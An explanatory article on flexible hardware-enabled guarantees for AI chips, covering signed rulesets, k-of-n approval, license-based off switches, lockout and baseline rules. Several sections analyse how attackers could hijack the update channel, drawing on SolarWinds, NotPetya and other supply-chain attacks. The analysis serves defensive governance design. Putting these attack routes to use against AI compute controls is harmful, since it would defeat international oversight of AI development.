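# Risks created by updatable governance rules on AI chips

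## What updatable rules on AI chips are and how an update reaches a chip

Updatable governance rules on AI chips are limits on computation that the chip itself enforces and that an outside authority can replace after the chip is sold. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Some researchers want to regulate AI through these chips because training a leading model takes a very large number of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated. They want to be able to change the rules on chips already in use because nobody can foresee which uses of AI will prove dangerous.

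The debate centers on a proposal called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher with the British funding agency ARIA, developed the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), a report that ARIA commissioned and Dalrymple co-wrote, sets out a broader version. The report starts from a familiar problem in arms control, that governments hesitate to restrict their own AI industries without assurance that their rivals will do the same. Because no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust, the chip would take the inspector's place.

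### The parts of a flexHEG

A guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about them, and block work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several places for it, including the AI chip, the memory beside the chip, and the network interface controller, which links a server to the rest of the data center. They think the network controller is the most promising part for an outside team to modify, because it is on the main path between servers and because other firms can already supply it. The guarantee processor's design would be open source so that a suspicious buyer could search it for hidden functions.

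A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. Sensors detect attempts to get inside, for example through a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when it is cut. The enclosure then erases the chip's secret keys and may also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could probably break the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

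The ruleset is the list of rules that a governed chip enforces on what it may compute. It is software stored on the chip with the guarantee processor's firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), and a signed update can replace it. One simple rule would cap the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a single model. Because thousands of chips share such a job, each guarantee processor would keep a separate tally for every chip whose work fed into its data, and pass the tallies along with its results. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, sends the result to a second chip that performs 1,000, and gets it back, a running total reaches 5,000 when the true figure is 3,000. Other rules might require a safety test partway through training. No rule can cover the purpose of a computation. For example, a search for security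 holes looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them.

### One update, from draft to expiry

The update channel covers the writing, building, signing and delivery of a new ruleset, and the check on the chip. Suppose a group of governments has agreed to lower the cap on training runs from 10^27 operations to 10^26.

Programmers first turn the agreement into code. This may mean changing one number in a settings file or rewriting the guarantee processor's whole firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small change within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than a large one.

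The source code then goes through a compiler, which produces the file of machine instructions that the processor will run. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report on the same project, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wanted chip owners to be able to compile the published code themselves. If an owner's file is identical to the one supplied for the chip, the published code is what the chip will run. Without a build that outsiders can repeat, the owner has to trust a file that very few people can read.

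The new ruleset then needs cryptographic signatures from its approvers, the states, agencies or companies whose signatures count toward accepting it. Each approver keeps a private key secret, and the factory loads the matching public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, but anyone with the public key can check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which every approver must sign, though a chip could instead accept an update signed by at least k of the n approvers.

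Delivery is the easiest step. The update's safety depends on its signatures rather than its route, so the file can travel over the internet or on a disk carried into the building. A chip kept offline for security can therefore still get updates by disk, or it could use a data diode, a link that physically allows data to flow in only one direction.

The guarantee processor on the chip computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. It then checks the attached signatures one at a time against its stored public keys, skipping any signer who is not on its stored list or whom it has already counted. Once it has counted k valid signatures, it accepts the file. A second safeguard, rollback protection, rejects the file if its version number is lower than the one in secure memory. Otherwise an owner could install the 10^26 cap, prove that it was in place,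 and quietly go back to 10^27.

This procedure checks who approved the file but not what the new rules do, so a mistaken or abusive ruleset with enough valid signatures installs just as a good one would. In Dalrymple's original concept, each ruleset would restrict the content of later ones, so that no update could, for instance, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded in 2025 that early versions most likely could not do this. Someone would have to define notions such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then write a bottom layer of firmware to enforce the definitions. That layer could never be changed, so it would have to be correct from the start. They add that even if this were possible, those with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit that power.

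The last step is expiry. An owner who dislikes the lower cap could refuse to install it, so Aarne and Petrie give each update a limited lifetime, written into the update and measured by a clock on the chip. Their example is three months, with perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, when bugs are most likely. If an update expires before the owner installs a newer one, the chip goes into lockout, meaning it stops or restricts itself because its ruleset or license has expired or forbids the work. To keep a disagreement over the next ruleset from causing a lockout, some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current one.

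When a chip's ruleset or license expires, the chip can fall back to a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of computations that are always permitted. The baseline might allow any work on a small cluster with a low-bandwidth connection to the outside, along with particular models that authorities have irrevocably signed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Nobody can force a change to the baseline, even to repair it.

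Designers have differed on how often chips should be updated. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk given two months before the three reports appeared, wanted policies that could change "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI emergency as it unfolds. On the three-month schedule, an owner who renewed yesterday can ignore today's new rule for almost three months. The faster schedule depends on a steady supply of freshly signed rulesets, which Dalrymple would broadcast to the chips through data diodes. If chips also locked out whenever a ruleset failed to arrive on time, a signing office that went offline for an afternoon would stop them all, whereas most owners on the three-month schedule would not notice. Petrie and colleagues make the interval programmable, so an update could shorten it on chips already in data centers.

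### Why an off switch works by withholding a license

A government could not stop a particular data center by sending its chips a stop command, as Petrie and colleagues explain in a footnote. The owner controls the cables and so decides which messages reach the chips. An owner who expects a stop command can block it, and the chips keep running.

In the workable design, a chip stops or restricts its work unless it has an operating license, which is a signed, time-limited permission. The authority sends new licenses at regular intervals and shuts a chip down by not sending one. An owner who blocks these messages is worse off, because the chip locks when its license runs out. The owner cannot forge a license without the private key, and cannot reuse an old one if rollback protection and the secure clock work. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the chip measures time by its own working cycles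 instead of the date, an owner can leave it idle and save up licensed time for later.

This design has a drawback that contributes to most of the dangers of updatable rules. The chip cannot detect why a license is missing, so it locks whether an authority refused the license, a clerk forgot it, a strike delayed it, or a thief deleted the key needed to sign it.

### Proof, common rules and individual licenses

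The flexHEG design combines several quite different powers in one piece of hardware, and people often make mistakes when arguing about it because they treat those powers as one.

The mildest power is proving facts about a chip's use. The owner can have the guarantee processor sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" and show it to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing anything else. The owner can also decline and face any consequences imposed by other means. A verification-only chip has only this power, so it can prove facts about its location or use but cannot block any computation. It doesn't need forced updates because each signed statement identifies the rules it refers to.

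Enforcing one ruleset on everyone goes further, because the chip itself prevents the forbidden work. Since the rules are the same for all, whoever writes them cannot easily single out an opponent, but they can still affect some parties more than others. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses.

A discretionary license applies to a single device or owner. An authority may require one only for high-risk work, such as very large training runs, or for any use of the chip, in which case it can shut the chip off remotely by withholding the license. The usual argument for licenses is that a chip cannot detect every reason to stop a user. For example, a regulator may learn from the police that a customer is a front for smugglers, which no on-chip rule could discover. But an authority could also use this power to act on a grudge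 against a customer.

Location locks belong with the licenses, though they look like common rules. A chip with such a lock works only if a trusted server nearby replies quickly, and whoever runs the server can ignore messages from a chosen chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips send anonymous messages to prevent this, but note that an authority could refuse to answer them.

On a full flexHEG, only software separates the three powers. Unless the design forbids it, the signatures that change a training cap can also add a license requirement to chips that their owners bought for verification. An update can also change the list of approvers and the number of signatures that the next update needs. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep a chip from ever forcing its owner to report home would be to configure it for verification, perhaps with rules that owners adopt voluntarily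 for a fixed period, and to leave out forced updates. That would remove most of the danger, but also the ability to impose a new rule on an unwilling owner.

### What exists in December 2026

FlexHEGs exist as design reports, talks and prototypes. No company or government appears to run a fleet of AI chips under an updatable ruleset like those in the reports. The 2024 team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Another prototype infers what a chip is doing from its power consumption. Petrie and Aarne hoped for a system ready for large data centers by 2027. They also estimated that once a manufacturer began work on adding the mechanism to its chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development.

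Some of the technology needed for updatable rules is already in commercial use. Many devices accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, and IBM sells cryptographic processors in tamper-responsive enclosures. A cruder version could therefore arrive much sooner than a flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne think a chipmaker may be able to write new firmware for existing chips that makes them stop working unless they receive periodic authorization. One company's key would control this off switch, without the multi-party signing that the flexHEG proposal relies on to prevent abuse.

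Policy has so far focused on where chips are. Location checking has become a leading proposal against chip smuggling, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The news agency IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia said at the start of December it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for government audits. The tool reports this information but has no ruleset to enforce. In Congress, three chip-security bills could be added to the annual defense bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require some means of checking that exported chips have not been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

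### Who could do harm through the update channel

An outsider who steals enough signing keys, corrupts the build or finds a flaw in the chip's check could lift the rules from every chip at once, or lock every chip at once. Insiders can also cause harm by mistake. Petrie and colleagues listed a faulty update and a deleted private key among the open problems in 2024. Finally, the rightful controllers can use valid keys and follow the procedure for purposes its founders did not have in mind. Better cryptography helps a good deal against outside attackers and somewhat against mistakes, but it can't stop an approver from misusing a genuine signature unless the chip also requires the signature of somebody who objects.

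## Who can sign a new rule and who can block one

Under k-of-n signing, anyone who wants to force an abusive ruleset onto the chips needs k signatures, whether from dishonest approvers or stolen keys. Blocking a ruleset, including the renewal of one about to expire, takes n − k + 1 refusals, which leaves fewer than k willing approvers. Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block as n − k, which is one too few. With five approvers and k = 3, two refusals still leave the three signatures the chip requires.

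Raising k, the number of signatures required, by one means that a forger needs one more key and that one fewer refusal is enough to block a rule. Suppose there are five approvers, each key has a 5% chance of being controlled by a thief or a corrupt official, each approver has a 10% chance of refusing to sign a given renewal, and all these events are independent. For k = 3, the chance that at least three keys are in the wrong hands is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The same method gives the chance of forgery for other values of k and the chance that refusals block a renewal.

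| Signatures required (k) | Chance of forging | Refusals that block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

The blocking figures are for one renewal. If rulesets expire every three months, requiring all five signatures gives an 88% chance that at least one renewal fails in a year, compared with about 3.4% if three signatures are enough (k = 3).

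The same trade-off arises when a cryptographic key is shared among several people. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it. He called the scheme very robust when n = 2k − 1, which for five people means k = 3, and warned that a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group". *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, describes how any five of seven people can recover the master key of the internet's domain name system. Thieves would have to win over five of them, and the loss of three would make recovery impossible. Those seven people have little reason to refuse, but governments voting on AI rules would often have a reason to.

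### Approvers who fail together

The table overstates the safety of high thresholds because real approvers are not independent. In March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys. *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, reports that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four. A separate organization held the fifth, but in November 2021 it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. By compromising one Sky Mavis employee, the attackers got all five signatures, and the company took six days to notice.

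Governments would presumably guard their keys better than a games company did. But the weak point in that case was an administrative favor between two signers, and states do such favors too. For instance, a small country might let an ally run its signing office. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, which would at least avoid counting dependent states as independent signers.

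A small shared risk greatly raises the chance of forging. Suppose the 5% chance for each key includes a 1% chance of one event that exposes all five, such as a flaw in a signing device that every approver bought from the same supplier. The chance of forging is then about 1.1% for k = 3 and 1% for k = 5, so requiring two more signatures gives almost no extra protection. Approvers can also make the same mistake when no key has been exposed. They all review the same source code and compiled file, so a flaw that one team misses may well get past the others.

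Refusals also come in clusters. If two of the five approvers are allies who always vote together, the chance of a block at k = 3 rises from 0.86% to 2.8%. If all five must approve, the alliance lowers that chance from 41% to 34%, because there are fewer separate decisions that can block the rule.

### New rules by consensus, renewals by majority

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the current one. This veto over new rules is meant to prevent abuse, since no group can then use the chips against a member that objects. But the approver most tolerant of risk limits how cautious the rules can be, and adding approvers tends to make the rules less cautious and the process slower. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto anyway, because without one, a state couldn't stop the others from adopting rules aimed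 at it.

The extension rule guards against sabotage as well as failed negotiations. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it would disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

In the five-approver example, this configuration keeps the chance of forging a new ruleset at 0.00003% and cuts the chance of a lockout to 0.86%. Any particular new rule still has a 41% chance of being vetoed, but the old rules then stay in force and the chips keep running. A repair to a faulty ruleset also counts as a new ruleset, so a single approver could block the repair while the majority kept extending the faulty ruleset. Petrie and Aarne propose a lower threshold for small changes, which would help with some repairs but not with a rewrite of the firmware.

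The European Union's sanctions on Russia show how governments behave under such rules. From 2022, all 27 member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets. In December 2025, the Council of the EU moved the freeze to a legal basis that needs only a qualified majority, according to SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies. A senior diplomat told Euronews (2025) that the purpose was to avoid renewing the freeze twice a year. SIEPS warns that countries strongly opposed to the change may retaliate by blocking other decisions that need unanimity, and Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the Council exceeded its legal powers.

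Other sanctions still needed unanimity. In June 2026 governments renewed sanctions for twelve months instead of six for the first time, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). The longer term halves the number of opportunities for a veto. In September another regime, which freezes the assets of about 3,000 people and companies, was one day from expiry without an agreement, according to *The EU fails to agree a Russia sanctions rollover* (Verhelst and Vinocur, 2026). France and Slovakia were holding out, Euronews reported in *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026).

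The comparison with sanctions is good evidence that renewal deadlines attract bargaining, but weaker evidence of how often approvers would let a chip ruleset lapse. Sanctions stop restricting people when they lapse, whereas chips lock if their ruleset lapses without an extension. A country that refused to sign would have its own chips locked too, which ought to make refusals rarer.

### The secret second signature

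Letting a majority extend a ruleset also creates a loophole. Suppose all five approvers sign a ruleset that lowers the cap on training runs from 10^27 operations to 10^26. Three of them then secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and load it onto chips in some of their own data centers. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because it only stops chips from returning to an older ruleset, and these chips never installed the newer one. The chips also cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. If an extension needed only one signature, a single approver could do this alone.

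One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but that makes a lockout easier. If there are only three approvers and a majority is enough, any two could extend the old rules in secret, or refuse together and make demands of the third. Requiring all three would end secret extensions, since the victim would have to sign. It would also let any one of them lock every chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome that power as a way for a worried minority to insist on more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

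Another remedy is for chips to prove remotely which ruleset they are running. This catches cheating on any chip that responds, but a government could claim that chips running in a secret data center were lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy would keep each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number every signature and would not sign two documents with conflicting lifetimes. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key, so one undeclared copy of the key would make the proof worthless.

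*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a related method for software releases, called CHAINIAC. Witnesses accept a package for release only if enough of its developers have signed it, and the system timestamps each release. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that witnesses had published it, the three conspirators would have to act in the open. The other two approvers could then respond, though they could not stop the extension. The witnesses would also be a k-of-n group, so they too could collude or refuse.

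### Updates that change the signers

A rule system can hardly avoid letting updates change the approvers, because a chip may run for years, and in that time a government could lose its key or leave the agreement. But whoever controls one update can use it to replace the approvers and so control every later update.

An attacker who holds three keys under a 3-of-5 rule can sign a ruleset that leaves the training cap unchanged but replaces the five approvers' keys with a single key of the attacker's own. Once the chips accept it, the old approvers' signatures are no longer valid, and rollback protection prevents the approvers from restoring the earlier version. The 0.12% in the table is therefore the chance of permanently losing control of the chips. The three-month expiry date does not help, because only the attacker can sign a renewal.

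Something very similar happened to Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on April 1, 2026. Any two of five council members could approve administrative changes, which took effect immediately. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, found that the attacker had misled two members into approving transactions in advance, and that these approvals had no expiry date. A change in the council's membership on March 27 cancelled them, but the attacker had obtained new ones by March 30. The approved transactions gave the attacker administrative control, which the attacker used to loosen the platform's other safeguards and take about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes. BlockSec found no stolen keys and no flaw in the code. Drift's own statement, quoted in Garcia's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026), also describes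 a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers.

BlockSec recommends a delay before such changes take effect, along with a higher threshold and approvals that expire. On chips, a delay would give the old approvers time to sign a cancellation with a higher version number. This protects an owner who wants to receive the cancellation, but it doesn't stop an owner who is working with the attacker from keeping the cancellation from reaching the chips.

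Separating the power to name signers from the power to sign rules adds further protection. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on software updates for embedded devices, explains how The Update Framework, a general security design, does this. A "root" role vouches for the other signers, and its keys stay on machines with no internet connection. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing digital identities, addresses the case where a thief switches to new keys before the owner notices the theft. The owner commits in advance to the next set of keys, which stay unused until the switch, so the thief also needs keys that have not been exposed through use.

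These measures help a good deal, but the root role also needs a threshold, which brings back the same trade-off with worse consequences. If all five approvers must agree to change the list and one permanently loses its key, nobody can ever replace that key, because doing so requires the missing signature. Under Aarne and Petrie's configuration, no new ruleset could ever pass again, and the majority could at best keep extending the last one. A four-of-five rule for the list would survive one lost key but not two.

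### How far a baseline ruleset limits the power to block

On chips with a baseline ruleset, approvers who refuse to sign can take away only what the baseline doesn't already allow. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could remove the need for the extension rule, and therefore for the secret second signature. A generous baseline would also make states more willing to accept k-of-n signing without a veto, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips revert to the baseline.

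This protects some users more than others. A university lab with a small cluster could carry on as before, and so could a company that runs an approved model for its customers. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips used for running models might stay on the baseline permanently, without a license. A developer training a frontier model would have to stop, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research.

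Someone must also sign the list of approved models. If a single state can approve its own models, it can undermine the international rules. If approval takes k signatures, a minority large enough to block it can keep a rival's model off the list long before any ruleset expires. Approval also cannot be revoked, although people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release.

A cruder fallback would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from RAND, a research organization, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its license expires. This is much easier to build because the chip doesn't have to assess clusters or models, but it protects large owners when it should protect small ones. A hospital with eight chips would be left with less than a tenth of one, while the owner of 100,000 would still have the equivalent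 of 1,000.

The better kind of baseline is hard to build for two reasons. First, the chip has to verify that it belongs to a small cluster by measuring how much data the cluster can exchange with the outside. Otherwise an owner could split a large cluster into many "small" ones that cooperate. Second, somebody has to set the limit in advance. Petrie and Aarne observe that a generous limit gives up much of the power to govern, while a strict one is little better than having no baseline.

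The approvers cannot force a repair to the baseline, because if they could overwrite it, they could also abolish it. Suppose the baseline's bandwidth check has a flaw that lets a large cluster pass for a small one. Any owner could then escape every rule by refusing the next update and waiting for the current ruleset to expire, which would leave only the flawed baseline in force. Better training methods could have the same effect without any bug, because an amount of computing that looked harmless when the designers chose the limit could become enough for something dangerous.

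The approvers would have to persuade the owner to install the repair. Aarne and Petrie describe one way to do this when discussing a related scheme, a "ratchet", in which owners can refuse any update and so accept only those that give them more freedom. Chips with newer firmware could withhold advanced models from any chip that cannot prove it has the update. This would give owners a reason to install the repair unless they were content with the models already on their chips.

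## Attackers who take over the update channel

A hijacked update is a malicious change that reaches a device through its trusted update channel and passes the device's checks. The attacker does not need to open any chips, because owners install the update as they would any other.

Tampering with chips individually is much more laborious than hijacking an update, which takes about as much effort for a million chips as for ten and leaves every enclosure intact. To tamper with chips by hand, an attacker has to obtain each one and get through its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that escaping a licensing rule this way might mean modifying thousands or even millions of chips. Inspectors are also more likely to detect tampering as the number of altered chips grows. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand finished devices gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered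 ones.

Petrie and Aarne mention the theft of authorization keys in one line of their threat analysis. The best evidence on how such attacks happen comes from ordinary software.

### SolarWinds and the poisoned build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders were in the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to Orion without anyone noticing. They began inserting code for the actual attack in February 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), and SolarWinds sent the affected versions to customers between March and June.

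The attackers worked at the build stage, where an automated system turns source code into a finished program. They installed a tool that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical report by one of the firms that investigated, describes safeguards in the tool that kept builds from failing, since a failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* confirms that the attackers never modified the company's stored source code, so a review of that code would not have found the backdoor.

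SolarWinds then signed the finished file as usual, so the signature was genuine when customers' computers checked it. The Hacker News (2021) reported early evidence that the attackers had also got into the company's signing system, but they hardly needed that access because they made the swap before the company signed the file.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but the attackers went on to break into less than 1% of them. In CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and two intelligence bodies counted fewer than ten compromised federal agencies and judged that the attackers aimed to gather intelligence. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports that six weeks later the White House counted at least nine agencies and about 100 companies, and that the attackers had complete access to files and email.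 SolarWinds' own estimate is slightly lower, at fewer than 100 customers in all.

The spying went unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. The security firm FireEye discovered it in November 2020 after detecting an intrusion into its own systems. Two customers had already contacted SolarWinds' support staff about what now seems to have been the same attack, according to SC Media. After the attack became public, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected products.

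According to SolarWinds, customers could not have been hacked this way if they downloaded the update but never installed it, or if they ran it only on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Expiring rulesets on AI chips, which are meant to stop owners from avoiding new rules, would also make it hard to avoid a poisoned update. An owner who doesn't install a new ruleset ends up in lockout or on the baseline ruleset, so a poisoned update would reach nearly every working chip within about three months.

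### NotPetya and the hijacked server

Many Ukrainian companies use the accounting program M.E.Doc to file their taxes. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security firm ESET, found a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates, from April 14, May 15 and June 22, 2017. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code. Several updates in between did not contain the backdoor, which SecurityWeek takes as a sign that the company did not know about the intrusion.

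On June 27 the attackers used the backdoor to send out NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but was meant to destroy data. It overwrote the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up. Cisco's security researchers examined M.E.Doc's server and concluded that every infection had begun with M.E.Doc's update system, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* explains that the attackers had used the stolen credentials to make the update server pass customers' connections on to a machine of their own.

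SC Magazine's *Cisco Talos NotPetya analysis* dates the break-in to six weeks before the attack. The first backdoored update came out more than ten weeks before the attack, so the attackers must have had some access before the reported break-in. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in the software foundation's catalog of supply-chain attacks, reports that they probably also controlled the company's source code system and signing keys.

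Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine. Multinationals with offices there were also hit, and the shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A White House assessment later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Much of that damage occurred because NotPetya could spread between computers on a network. A malicious ruleset might not be able to spread that way, but it would have less need to, because every governed chip has to install it anyway.

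### Nvidia's mining limiter and its stolen certificates

The closest precedent for a chip that restricts its owner's computations is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games released in February 2021. Nvidia added a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep miners from buying up the supply. The company said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

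A few weeks later Nvidia released a test version of its driver that accidentally included internal development code, which switched the limiter off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and miners could keep using them.

This case involved no attack, but it shows what would happen if a validly signed update that lifted a rule ever got out. Owners who wanted the rule gone would install the update at once and refuse its replacement. On a chip with expiring rulesets, they could keep using the update only until it expired. Expiry would have worked well against the miners, though three months is a long time if the rule concerns dangerous AI models.

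In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and, by its own account, took about a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limiter from its cards. Among the files it published were two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired years before, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software.

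An approver's stolen key would be dangerous for as long as chips kept the matching public key on their list of trusted keys, and removing it would itself require an update with enough signatures. A rule that costs people money also gives them a reason to target whoever can change it, and rules on frontier AI training would cost far more than a limit on cryptocurrency mining.

### Notepad++ and the chosen few

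In a more recent case, attackers used the update system of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, between June and December 2025. Security researchers think the attackers probably worked for the Chinese state. They broke into the company that hosted the program's website and redirected update requests from certain users to the attackers' server, which supplied malicious installers. The program's updater did not check signatures strictly enough to reject these installers. Don Ho, the developer, disclosed the attack in February 2026, after tightening the checks.

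A flexHEG that checked signatures properly would have rejected the bad files in the Notepad++ attack. But the attack shows that a hijacker can send the bad version to a few targets while everyone else, in this case nearly all Notepad++ users, gets the good one and has no bad file to find.

### What a hijacker could do with AI chips

A hijacked ruleset could forbid all work and lock every chip that installed it. If the ruleset set a later date for the ban to take effect, chips that had installed it weeks apart would stop at the same moment, and any tests before then would look normal. Petrie and Aarne expect that states might try to plant sabotage triggered by a signal or a timer. They also describe a subtler form, in which chips make unpredictable errors that slow down a rival's research, and compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

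NotPetya's victims could wipe their computers and reinstall clean software. A locked chip needs a new ruleset with valid signatures, which the approvers couldn't supply if the hijacked update had also replaced their keys. The flexHEG design keeps the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, which would save the hardware from physical destruction. But a chip locked this way would stay locked unless the manufacturer had a way to reload it by hand.

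Attackers could also use the update channel to secretly lift the rules for one party, for example by exempting one country's chips from the training cap. Everyone else's chips would behave as before. Asking the exempt chips to prove which rules they were running wouldn't help much, because they would truthfully report the official ruleset, which contains the exemption.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over 54 days, Petrie and Aarne report. At that pace, a country whose exemption went unnoticed for nine months, as the SolarWinds compromise did, could finish about five such training runs. Each poisoned ruleset would expire after three months, but an attacker who controlled the build system would poison its replacements too.

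The third use is spying. In some designs the guarantee processor can read the chip's memory as well as the data passing in and out. Petrie and Aarne say an attacker trying to steal a model might need to compromise only one device. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that hardware for monitoring AI chips could also be used to spy on legitimate users. A hijacker would gain whatever access the monitors had.

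Spying is also the easiest of these harms to prevent, because the attacker has to get the stolen data out. Orion's backdoor was useless on servers without internet access. A data diode that let rulesets in and nothing out would give AI chips the same protection. It wouldn't prevent a lockout or a secret exemption, since neither needs to send data out.

### How the defenses would have fared

The main protection in the flexHEG proposal is to require several approvers to sign each update. Reproducible builds add a check on the update file itself, because outsiders can rebuild it from the published source code and see whether they get an identical file. A public update log lists every released update in a form that anyone can read and nobody can alter afterwards, and devices can be built to refuse files that are not on it.

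| Case | Stage where it went wrong | Several signers | Reproducible builds | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build | No help if all sign the same file | Would have exposed the swap | Little help alone |
| NotPetya | Delivery, probably also source code and keys | Helps if the other signers check the code | Helps unless the source itself was altered | Records which versions went out |
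| Nvidia's driver | Writing and release | Helps if another signer tests the driver | No help | No help |
| Nvidia's certificates | Signing | Strong protection | Exposes forgeries afterwards | Makes forgeries visible |
| Notepad++ | Delivery and checking | Helps only if the updater checks signatures | Exposes the fake file if someone has a copy | Makes secret versions visible |

Requiring k of n signatures on an update makes stolen keys much less useful, but it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. If five governments had each received the finished Orion file, read the clean source code and signed, the update would still have shipped with a backdoor and five valid signatures. An extra signature protects against this kind of attack only if the signer has checked something the other signers have not.

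Reproducible builds would make those checks independent. Each approver would compile the ruleset on its own machines and sign only if its file matched the others. The attackers would then have had to corrupt the build systems of at least k governments in exactly the same way. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after the attack, and now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results. A dishonest insider with enough authority could still reach all three because they belong to one company, but the change is an improvement and evidently practical for a commercial product.

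Comparing builds can still miss a backdoor if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Approvers could guard against this by using compilers with different origins, though that makes it harder to get identical files.

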